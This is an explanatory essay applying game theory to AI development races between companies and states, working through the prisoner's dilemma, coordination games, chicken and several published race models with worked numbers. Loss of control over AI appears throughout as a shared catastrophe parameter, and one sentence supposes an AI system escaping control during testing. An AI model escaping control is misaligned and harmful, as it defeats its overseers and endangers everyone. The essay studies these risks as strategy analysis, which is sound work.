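# Stable strategies among AI developers and states under uncertainty: what game theory finds and what it assumes

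## What makes a set of strategies stable?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first gave it a general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and military planners have used it ever since. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments must choose how fast to develop the technology without knowing what their rivals will do. Some want to predict whether rivals will race, while others want to know which agreements to slow down would hold.

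In game theory, a set of choices is stable if no participant would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Under this narrow definition, a stable outcome can be bad for every participant, and it can disappear when circumstances change.

### Checking the cells

Two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, must each choose between racing, which puts speed ahead of safety, and restraint, which means slowing, pausing or keeping to safe practice. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Alder and Birch are the players, and racing and restraint are their strategies. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, such as "Alder races, Birch restrains". A player's payoff from a profile is a number that represents how much that player values the result. The table lists Alder's payoff first.

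| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Alder races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A profile is stable if neither developer could do better by switching alone. Mutual restraint is not stable, because Alder has 6 there and would have 8 if it raced while Birch held back. The profile where only Alder races is not stable either, because Birch has 2 there and would have 4 if it raced too. The same reasoning rules out the profile where only Birch races. Mutual racing is the only stable profile, since a developer that held back alone would drop from 4 to 2.

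A quicker way to check stability is to look at best responses. Alder's best response to a given choice by Birch is the strategy that gives Alder the highest payoff against it. In this table, racing is the best response to both restraint (8 against 6) and racing (4 against 2). It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. A profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) says that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first gives its player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The paper proves that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may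 randomise, and notes that two equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs.

Nash's test for stability covers changes by only one player at a time. Alder and Birch would each gain, from 4 to 6, if both switched to restraint, but mutual racing still passes the test because *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. A treaty or law can still be included in the analysis if it changes the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fined each racer 3. Alder's payoff from racing would fall from 8 to 5 if Birch showed restraint and from 4 to 1 if Birch raced, making restraint the dominant strategy.

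### Three games from one table

Small changes to the numbers produce the games that most models of AI competition start from. The payoffs below apply to either developer, since the two are in the same position.

| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Cells that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Both race |
| Coordination game | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Both restrain; both race |
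| Chicken | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | One races and the other restrains, either way round |

The table for Alder and Birch was a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against a partner who stays silent. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, but both do worse when both confess than when neither does. Any game has this structure if each player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. In the AI versions, defecting means racing. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better, so neither better intelligence about a rival nor trust in that rival would change its choice.

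Now suppose that being first is worth less, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 8 to 5. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, since a developer who broke away would get 5 instead of 6. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because holding back alone yields only 2. This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing.

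Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If Alder puts the chance that Birch will restrain at *q*, then Alder's average payoff is 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from restraint and 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is better only when *q* is above two thirds. Alder would race if it thought the odds were even, which is why game theorists call mutual racing the "risk-dominant" equilibrium of this game. If restraint succeeds only when every player restrains, adding players makes success less likely. With five rivals, each independently as likely as not to restrain, the chance that all five do so is one in 32. Information about the rival is very valuable in this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Theorists use a separate concept, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, for games in which each player knows something that the others do not.

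In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The original numbers produce this game if mutual racing pays 0 instead, perhaps because two hurried projects at once would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Mutual restraint is again unstable, because a developer who breaks away gets 8. Mutual racing is also unstable, because a developer who gives way gets 2 instead of 0. The stable outcomes are the two in which one developer races and the other holds back, and each developer prefers the one in which it races.

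That gives each developer a motive to commit first, and visibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the tactic with Hernán Cortés, who by its account burned the ships that had brought his soldiers to Mexico and made sure that the Aztecs saw it. Because his soldiers could not retreat, their threat to fight was credible. In chicken the tactic works only if one player uses it, because two players who both commit will collide. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each developer races with probability one half. Against such a rival, racing and restraint both give an average payoff of 4, so neither developer has a reason to change strategy. One time in four, both race and get 0.

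### When the game repeats

Unlike Alder and Birch, who chose once, real developers choose again with every new model. A player who expects to face the same rival again can reward or punish the rival's current choice in a later round.

Return to the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Both developers adopt the following rule: restrain until somebody races, then race for ever. A developer who keeps to the rule collects 6 in every round, worth 6/(1 − *p*) in total. One who breaks it collects 8 now and 4 in each later round, worth 8 + 4*p*/(1 − *p*). The first sum is at least as large as the second whenever *p* is one half or more. Breaking the rule gains 2 today and loses 2 in every round after, so a player who cares enough about later rounds will not do it. Nor is the threat empty, because once both are racing neither gains by holding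 back alone. (Theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if it relies on no empty threats, and Markov perfect if, in addition, choices depend only on the present state of the race.)

The general result for repeated games is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough and there is no known final round, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure by itself can be an equilibrium. This includes restraint in every round, but also restraint in only half the rounds or a tenth of them. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

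In theory, cooperation collapses if both developers know which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, no later rounds remain to be affected, so the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both race. In the ninth, both know they will race in the tenth whatever they do now, so they have no reason to hold back and both race again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no set end, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this too, and so on. Even a slight suspicion that the rival might reciprocate can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

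How far these results apply to AI depends on whether there will be a next round. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, arrives once and ends the game. On that assumption, *p* is the chance that nobody develops AGI in the current round. The sooner developers expect AGI, the less the threat of later punishment deters them. Punishment also requires someone to notice the offence, and a rival's pace may be hard to observe.

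### Who the players are

Game theorists assume that players optimise, which is a weaker assumption than it sounds. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that a "self-interested" agent acts on its own preferences about states of the world, and need not want to harm others or care only about itself. Its preferences must be consistent. For example, if it prefers restraint to racing and racing to closing down, it must prefer restraint to closing down. When outcomes are uncertain, it weights each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest average, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Its preferences need not be wise, nor its beliefs true. Some theorists drop the assumption that players calculate and study populations that copy whatever succeeds, where the counterpart of an equilibrium is an evolutionarily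 stable strategy.

Unselfish players can therefore end up in a prisoner's dilemma, unless their good intentions change how they rank the outcomes. Suppose Alder and Birch both care only about the safety of humanity, and each believes that reaching AGI before the other will make the world safer. Each might still rank the four cells exactly as in the first table, in which case both would race.

The payoffs also measure only how well the players do. When both prisoners stay silent, the result is good for them but bad for the people they robbed. Similarly, an outcome that is good for two AI companies may or may not be good for the public.

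A bolder simplification is to treat a company or a state as one player with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues do this explicitly, modelling two countries as the players and assuming that each guides the choices of its firms. This keeps the model manageable, since one that included every ministry, laboratory and investor would have no readable solution. But a group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors of a company are weighing whether to race, pause or merge with a rival. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers pausing, then merging, then racing, and the third prefers merging, then racing, then pausing. Majorities then favour racing over pausing, pausing over merging, and merging over racing, so the board has no consistent ranking to put in the payoff table.

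A state's goals can also change over time. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) stressed that leaders who sincerely want to keep the peace may change their minds and cannot bind their successors, so a state has to worry about what its rival will want later as well as what it wants now. Treating a state as one player is most defensible when its factions broadly agree about the choice at hand, or when one office makes the decision. When governments and companies want different things, treating them as one player may hide the conflict that determines the outcome.

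### Cold War origins

The prisoner's dilemma began at RAND, the American research organisation that published the model by Abraham and colleagues. After the Second World War, RAND recruited mathematicians to study military strategy, and it took up game theory because of its possible uses in nuclear strategy. In early 1950 two of the mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row, to see whether real people would settle into Nash's equilibrium. The players did not defect throughout, and Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied, in comments that Flood printed as a footnote, that a hundred linked rounds differ from a single round, and he described the punish-for-ever rule set out above. The mathematician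 Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied this reasoning to deterrence and bargaining. Schelling studied how people settle on one equilibrium when a game has several, and how a negotiator can gain by giving up options, as Cortés did. Abraham and colleagues count the book among the works that showed how countries can get stuck in outcomes that are bad for all of them and that no country can escape by acting alone.

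Jervis's 1978 article used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other. Jervis attributed this partly to the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Jervis then asked which changes in the payoffs would make cooperation likelier, and gave most weight to reducing how much a state loses by cooperating alone. The coordination game above shows this effect. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 2 to 3, the probability of Birch's restraint that Alder needs to expect before restraining falls from above two thirds to above one half.

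Jervis thought that officials as well as analysts used such rankings, and cited a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three outcomes: Britain building a railway alone, Russia building one alone, and both building. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favored building. It left out the fourth outcome, in which neither country built a railway, and Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

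## Is the contest between states a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue that the United States cannot slow its AI development because China would press on are describing something close to a prisoner's dilemma. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that neither companies nor countries can risk holding back while their competitors continue. Others reply that the contest is a coordination game, in which both states would hold back if each expected the other to. The difference matters for policy because a believable sign that the rival is holding back can sustain restraint in a coordination game but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

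### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues built a model that can produce either game. Two states choose once, at the same time, between racing ("accelerated" development) and restraint ("baseline"). One of them is certain to develop AGI first, so restraint means developing it more carefully, not giving it up. The state that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt what the first has developed. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either state races, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. This loss represents a shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that harms both states whoever caused it, whether through loss of control, misuse or war between great powers.

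The table gives a state's average payoff in each case. The numbers assume that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3.

| | Average payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Restrain alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 4 |

If a state's rival restrains itself, the state can raise its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by racing, a gain of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, but racing also exposes the state to the hazard. Racing is therefore the better choice if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is the value of the head start, here 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

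If the rival races, racing in reply is again worth 1.6, since it raises the chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.5. This time it adds no further risk, because the rival has already imposed the hazard on both, so racing is always the better reply to a rival that races.

So the type of game depends on whether *c* is above or below 1.6. When *c* is 1, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 2, abandoning mutual restraint would lower a state's payoff from 6 to 5.6, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable in this case.

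Mutual restraint can be stable and still be hard to reach. Racing always brings the head start, but it adds the hazard only if the rival holds back. If a state puts the chance of that at *q*, the added hazard lowers its expected payoff by *qc*, and restraint is the better choice only if *qc* is greater than 1.6. With *c* at 2, the state must think its rival at least 80 per cent likely to hold back. The general threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. It falls to 50 per cent when *c* is 3.2 and to 10 per cent when *c* is 16, but it never reaches zero, so a state that is certain its rival will race does best by racing too, even if *c* stands for human extinction.

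That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work might change, and changing it alters the game. Suppose the danger lowers each state's payoff by 1 when one state races and by 4 when both do. Racing alone then yields 6.6, restraining alone 3.4 and mutual racing only 2, which makes the game chicken. If the reductions are 2 and 4 instead, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. An appendix to the RAND report dismisses chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but it holds *c* fixed whether one state races or both do. Two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong, and in that case a fixed *c* overstates the incentive to race.

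### Income while the race lasts

In a second version, the states choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round ends without AGI with probability *p*, and each state then collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Abraham and colleagues write *C* for each state's return when both restrain, *D* when both race, and *F* for a state that races alone.

If each state must pick one strategy and keep to it until the end, mutual restraint is stable when

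((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

When *c* is 1, the second bracket is 0.6 and the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. But when *p* is 0.9, restraint becomes stable even if it yields only about 0.07 more per round than racing alone, because the interim returns add up over a long wait and can outweigh the prize.

This helps restraint only if states earn more by holding back than by racing while they wait, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A country that gets better systems to market sooner would normally earn more. Suppose that a state that races while the other holds back earns an extra 0.1 per round, and that *c* is 2, the value at which the single-round game was a coordination game. Mutual restraint is still stable if *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 0.9, the wait is longer, and the extra income adds up to enough that mutual restraint is no longer stable.

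States that can react to each other can also adopt the punish-for-ever rule. If the interim returns are zero and *c* is 1, a state that keeps to the rule expects 6. A state that breaks it expects 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round, and otherwise enters a permanent race worth 5. Keeping to the rule is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.375. Faster detection shortens the round, which raises *p* and makes this condition easier to meet.

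Interim returns also complicate this. As *p* approaches 1, the condition for cooperation reduces to *C* > *D*, meaning that two restrained states earn more in the interim than two racing ones. Abraham and colleagues leave both values open, and their model does not determine which is larger.

### When one state is ahead

The RAND model puts both states in the same position. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. They consider a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work, and let each state either race or pause. Four quantities decide the outcome:

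- The capability gap is the leader's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control falls on both states. A safe win counts as 1, and the cost may be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty makes the result of the race harder to foresee. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their equations one state always wins, so in practice it measures how easily luck can overturn a lead.

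A pausing state slows down but stays in the contest, and if it wins, it wins safely. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

Write *W* for the winner's advantage, *r* for the 15 per cent risk, σ for the uncertainty, and *P* for the rival's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. A state will join a rival's pause if the cost of lost control is at least

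(*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *P* − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if the cost is at least

((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *P* − 1.

Roussel and colleagues combine the two thresholds for both states to get four "strategic worlds". In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both states race. "Trust" is the coordination game. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races. The next table shows what the formulas give for a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1).

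| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Laggard joins a pause if the cost is at least | Leader pauses even alone if the cost is at least | World if the cost is 2 | World if the cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust | Trust |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Preemption | Trust |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 | Subversion | Safe Harmony |

Subversion, in which only the laggard races, is the oddest of the four. In the bottom row, at a cost of 2, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time if both states pause and 38 per cent if it alone races. Even after allowing for the risk of losing control, racing raises its average payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader could respond by racing too, which would raise its own chance of winning from 62 to 88 per cent. But each of those wins would then carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the leader's average payoff would fall from 0.51 to 0.45,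 so it keeps pausing. The laggard fears catastrophe exactly as much as the leader does, but it races because it gives up little by not pausing.

This model also shows why mutual racing is not always stable. In the RAND model, a state that holds back while its rival races does nothing to reduce the danger. In this model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a state that pauses and still wins averts it. If losing control would be bad enough, a state does better to pause for that chance, even when its rival races.

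The formulas of Roussel and colleagues support a narrower claim than their statement that the temptation to cut corners peaks when rivals are neck and neck. A small gap is dangerous, as the middle row shows, but the cost needed to make a mutual pause stable is lowest when the two are exactly level, because any gap gives the laggard a stronger reason to refuse. An article in Lawfare argues on different grounds that the closer a contest over a powerful military technology is, the more sense cooperation makes for both sides. Even when the two states are level, with the cost at 2, each would have to think the other about 79 per cent likely to pause before pausing itself, almost the same figure as in the RAND example.

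The thresholds are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on this scale. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, but the model requires the extra risk that comes from hurrying. With a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It falls to about 0.8 if the uncertainty doubles, or if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7.

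Roussel and colleagues cite rising alarm since 2023 as evidence that states may be nearing the threshold. They point to an open letter for a six-month pause with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the new government safety institutes. They concede that competition still dominates. Alarm has risen, but none of this evidence measures the quantity used in the model, which is how bad either government thinks lost control would be compared with winning. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

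### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), an earlier model, adds the question of when to deploy. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The reason to wait is that a state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. Each state's payoff falls by 1 if there is a disaster and by some fraction of 1 if it loses the race. The paper calls this fraction "enmity" because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory.

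A laggard gambles on the crude system it already has when enmity is high and that system has a decent chance of working. If that laggard catches up, the world becomes safer, because it can then get the same performance from a system it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of success, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. A narrower gap may therefore raise or lower the risk, while greater enmity either raises it or has no effect.

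The two models differ on what a laggard does when it is very far behind. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it keeps racing unless losing control would be extremely harmful, while in that of Stafford and colleagues it gives up. Roussel and colleagues assume that disaster can strike only if a state wins, so a state with almost no chance of winning also runs almost no risk. Stafford and colleagues assume that any attempt can cause a disaster, whether or not it succeeds, so a state with no hope of winning would take on risk for no benefit. Their assumption would better fit an AI system that escapes control during testing. The models also differ on the leader, which in the 2022 model sometimes takes more risk itself to finish the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

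Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one worked case, losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. If an all-out deployment carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent, the leader and the laggard both deploy the most powerful version they can. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, there is one in which the leader waits as well. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore remove the equilibria in which either state waits. The same can happen with the RAND numbers. Research that halved *c* from 2 to 1 would turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had been holding back, for a payoff of 6 each, would then race and get 5 each.

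For policy, the laggard is harder to satisfy than the leader. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently second, and he wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual agreement. In these models, such a threat lowers the payoff from racing, while a deal that shared the benefits would raise the payoff from coming second.

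### Which payoffs are in dispute

The strongest statements that racing is the dominant strategy come from outside the formal literature. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them before arguing against their conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because a state could break out too easily and would gain too much by doing so. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a state can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, whereas those who fear AGI think that building it is the same act as using it. On that view, a state that held back would have no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well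 north of 50%".

The essay replies with a model in which mutual restraint means that nobody builds ASI and nothing changes, so the payoff is 0. Winning with a controllable system has a payoff of *W*, losing to a rival with one has a payoff of −*W*, and loss of control has a payoff of −*D* for both sides. If *d* is the probability that the winner loses control, a state that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. Mutual restraint is stable when this is negative, that is, when *d* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The disagreement is about the ratio of *D* to *W*. Someone who thinks that domination by a rival would be about as bad as extinction, and that victory would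 be about as good, will hold back only if the risk is very high.

The essay establishes that restraint could be stable at modest levels of risk, but this does not mean that states would choose it. By the reasoning used for the RAND model, each state must believe that the other will show restraint with a probability of at least (1 − *d*)*W*/(*dD*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 90 per cent when the risk is 11 per cent, just past the point where restraint becomes stable. It falls to 44 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent. The essay is right that the badness of losing cannot by itself turn this coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the badness of losing does affect how confident each state must be. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the 44 per cent threshold would rise to 71 per cent. The essay treats verification and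 assurance as the hard part.

The essay's payoff of zero for mutual restraint is also open to challenge. One reader objected that rapid progress might let the people now in charge escape ageing and death, so for them "nothing changes" would be a heavy loss rather than a zero. The essay's author thought that company chiefs might reason this way but that government officials probably would not.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most developed case that the contest is a coordination game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They accept the racers' premises, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and want to survive, but argue that these premises make racing reckless. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a great power's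 armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if control failed. It could be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, which is when control would be hardest. Even under control, it would give whoever ran it so much power at home that democracy might not survive. They conclude that, given these dangers, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

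Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification depends on how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back, and their paper gives two conflicting answers. Its payoff table appears to have two entries reversed, since as printed it makes restraint the dominant strategy, contrary to the text. With those entries swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, and even weak inspection could provide that much confidence. But the paper also describes a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, it builds, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The two thresholds differ because the table and the example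 differ on how bad it is to be the only state that holds back. If being dominated is the worst outcome for a state, as the premise of a decisive advantage suggests, it needs high confidence in its rival's restraint even when both sides badly want to avoid a race.

They expect verification to be feasible because an ASI project would need enormous data centres and would be distinct from civilian AI. They acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient methods, would make verification harder. Civilian and strategic projects also look hard to separate in practice. The leading American AI companies sell models to the public while pursuing what Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, describes as "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI systems to develop better ones.

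Another objection to racing is that victory would not be decisive. Roussel and colleagues credit Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) with important challenges to the assumption that it would be. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will, and that its margin over China is much smaller. AI that improved itself might widen the margin, but nobody knows how fast or how far. If the advantage were less than decisive, a race could leave both countries in an armed stand-off like the Cold War. The historical cases show that superior force does not guarantee political control, but they are weaker evidence about whether a lead in AI would be worth having, and states could have reason to race for a lead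 that was useful without being decisive.

In the RAND model, this objection amounts to a higher *B*. If coming second is worth 6 instead of 2, the head start is worth 0.8 instead of 1.6, and even a hazard of 1 is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Katzke and Futerman reach the same game from the opposite premise, by treating the advantage as decisive and the hazard as equally large. Together, the two arguments suggest that racing is too dangerous if the technology is decisive and not worth the risk if it isn't. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma if AI brings a large but limited advantage and hurrying adds only a modest danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seems to hold roughly this view. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that a moratorium by one side would hand China "an enormous advantage".

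*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state can also sabotage its rival. It finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

Some arguments for restraint do not rely on catastrophe. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), call the contest a stag hunt because the two countries would gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes such as overestimating each other's threats. Their argument holds only if the gains from cooperating exceed what a state could win by breaking away. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player. If it is not, a state might do better to hold back whatever its rival does, and the contest would be neither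 a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

Martin and Kelly (2026) claim in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a coordination game, that claim needs a qualification, because each state can choose only whether to restrain itself. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman looks to shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to create that confidence without trust.

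How confident a state can be about its rival's conduct depends on how the rival sees the danger, and the RAND model assumes that both states see it the same way. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers worry less than American technology leaders about AI as a threat to human existence and more about political and social disruption, and that Chinese companies, which have less computing power, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Suppose the United States puts *c* at 2 and China puts it at 1. Racing is then dominant for China, and the United States, knowing this, does better to race as well, for a payoff of 4 instead of 2.4, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race. Chan does see limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers, including cybersecurity, more seriously.

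## When does competition lead companies to cut safety?

A contest between states usually has two sides, but any number of companies can enter a market, merge or drop out. Each company also has a limited budget, so the money and computing power it uses to get ahead can't go toward making its systems safe. Economists can therefore ask whether a few large developers would be safer than many small ones, and whether giving developers more resources would make them safer or less safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, and developers have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on outsiders.

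### Dividing a budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm.

An invented example with the same ingredients shows how firms arrive at an equilibrium split between the two. Several firms have equal budgets. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 10. A firm that moves money into speed wins more often but makes each win more dangerous.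 With *n* firms, the two effects balance when each spends this fraction on speed:

1 / (1 + 2*n*/(*n* − 1)).

| Firms | Fraction spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Each firm's average payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 29% | −1.4 | −2.9 |

Risk rises with the number of firms because a firm with more rivals can gain more at their expense by hurrying. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to bring doom.

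They also find a critical market size, which is three in the example. Firms expect to gain from the achievement of AGI when the market is smaller than this and to lose when it is larger. They race even when they expect to lose, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. In the last column of the table, four firms each expect to lose 0.9 but stay in the race to avoid losing 2.7. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

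That could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris that firms in this position may want industry-wide rules, because rules that also bind their rivals relieve the pressure on them. But an established firm might ask for the same rules to keep out newcomers, so such requests are weak evidence for the model.

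### Resources, mergers and commitments

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner on average, but they reduce the risk of doom below the critical market size and increase it above that size. The example behaves the same way if firms also care less about later results. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so firms give its result more weight. When firms are few and expect to gain, each has more to lose from a careless win and shifts money to safety. When firms are many and expect to lose, waiting only leaves a rival to end the race soon, so each shifts money to speed. At one level of impatience, doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk from 22.9 to 22.1 per cent with two firms and raises it from 27.5 to 28.0 per cent with five.

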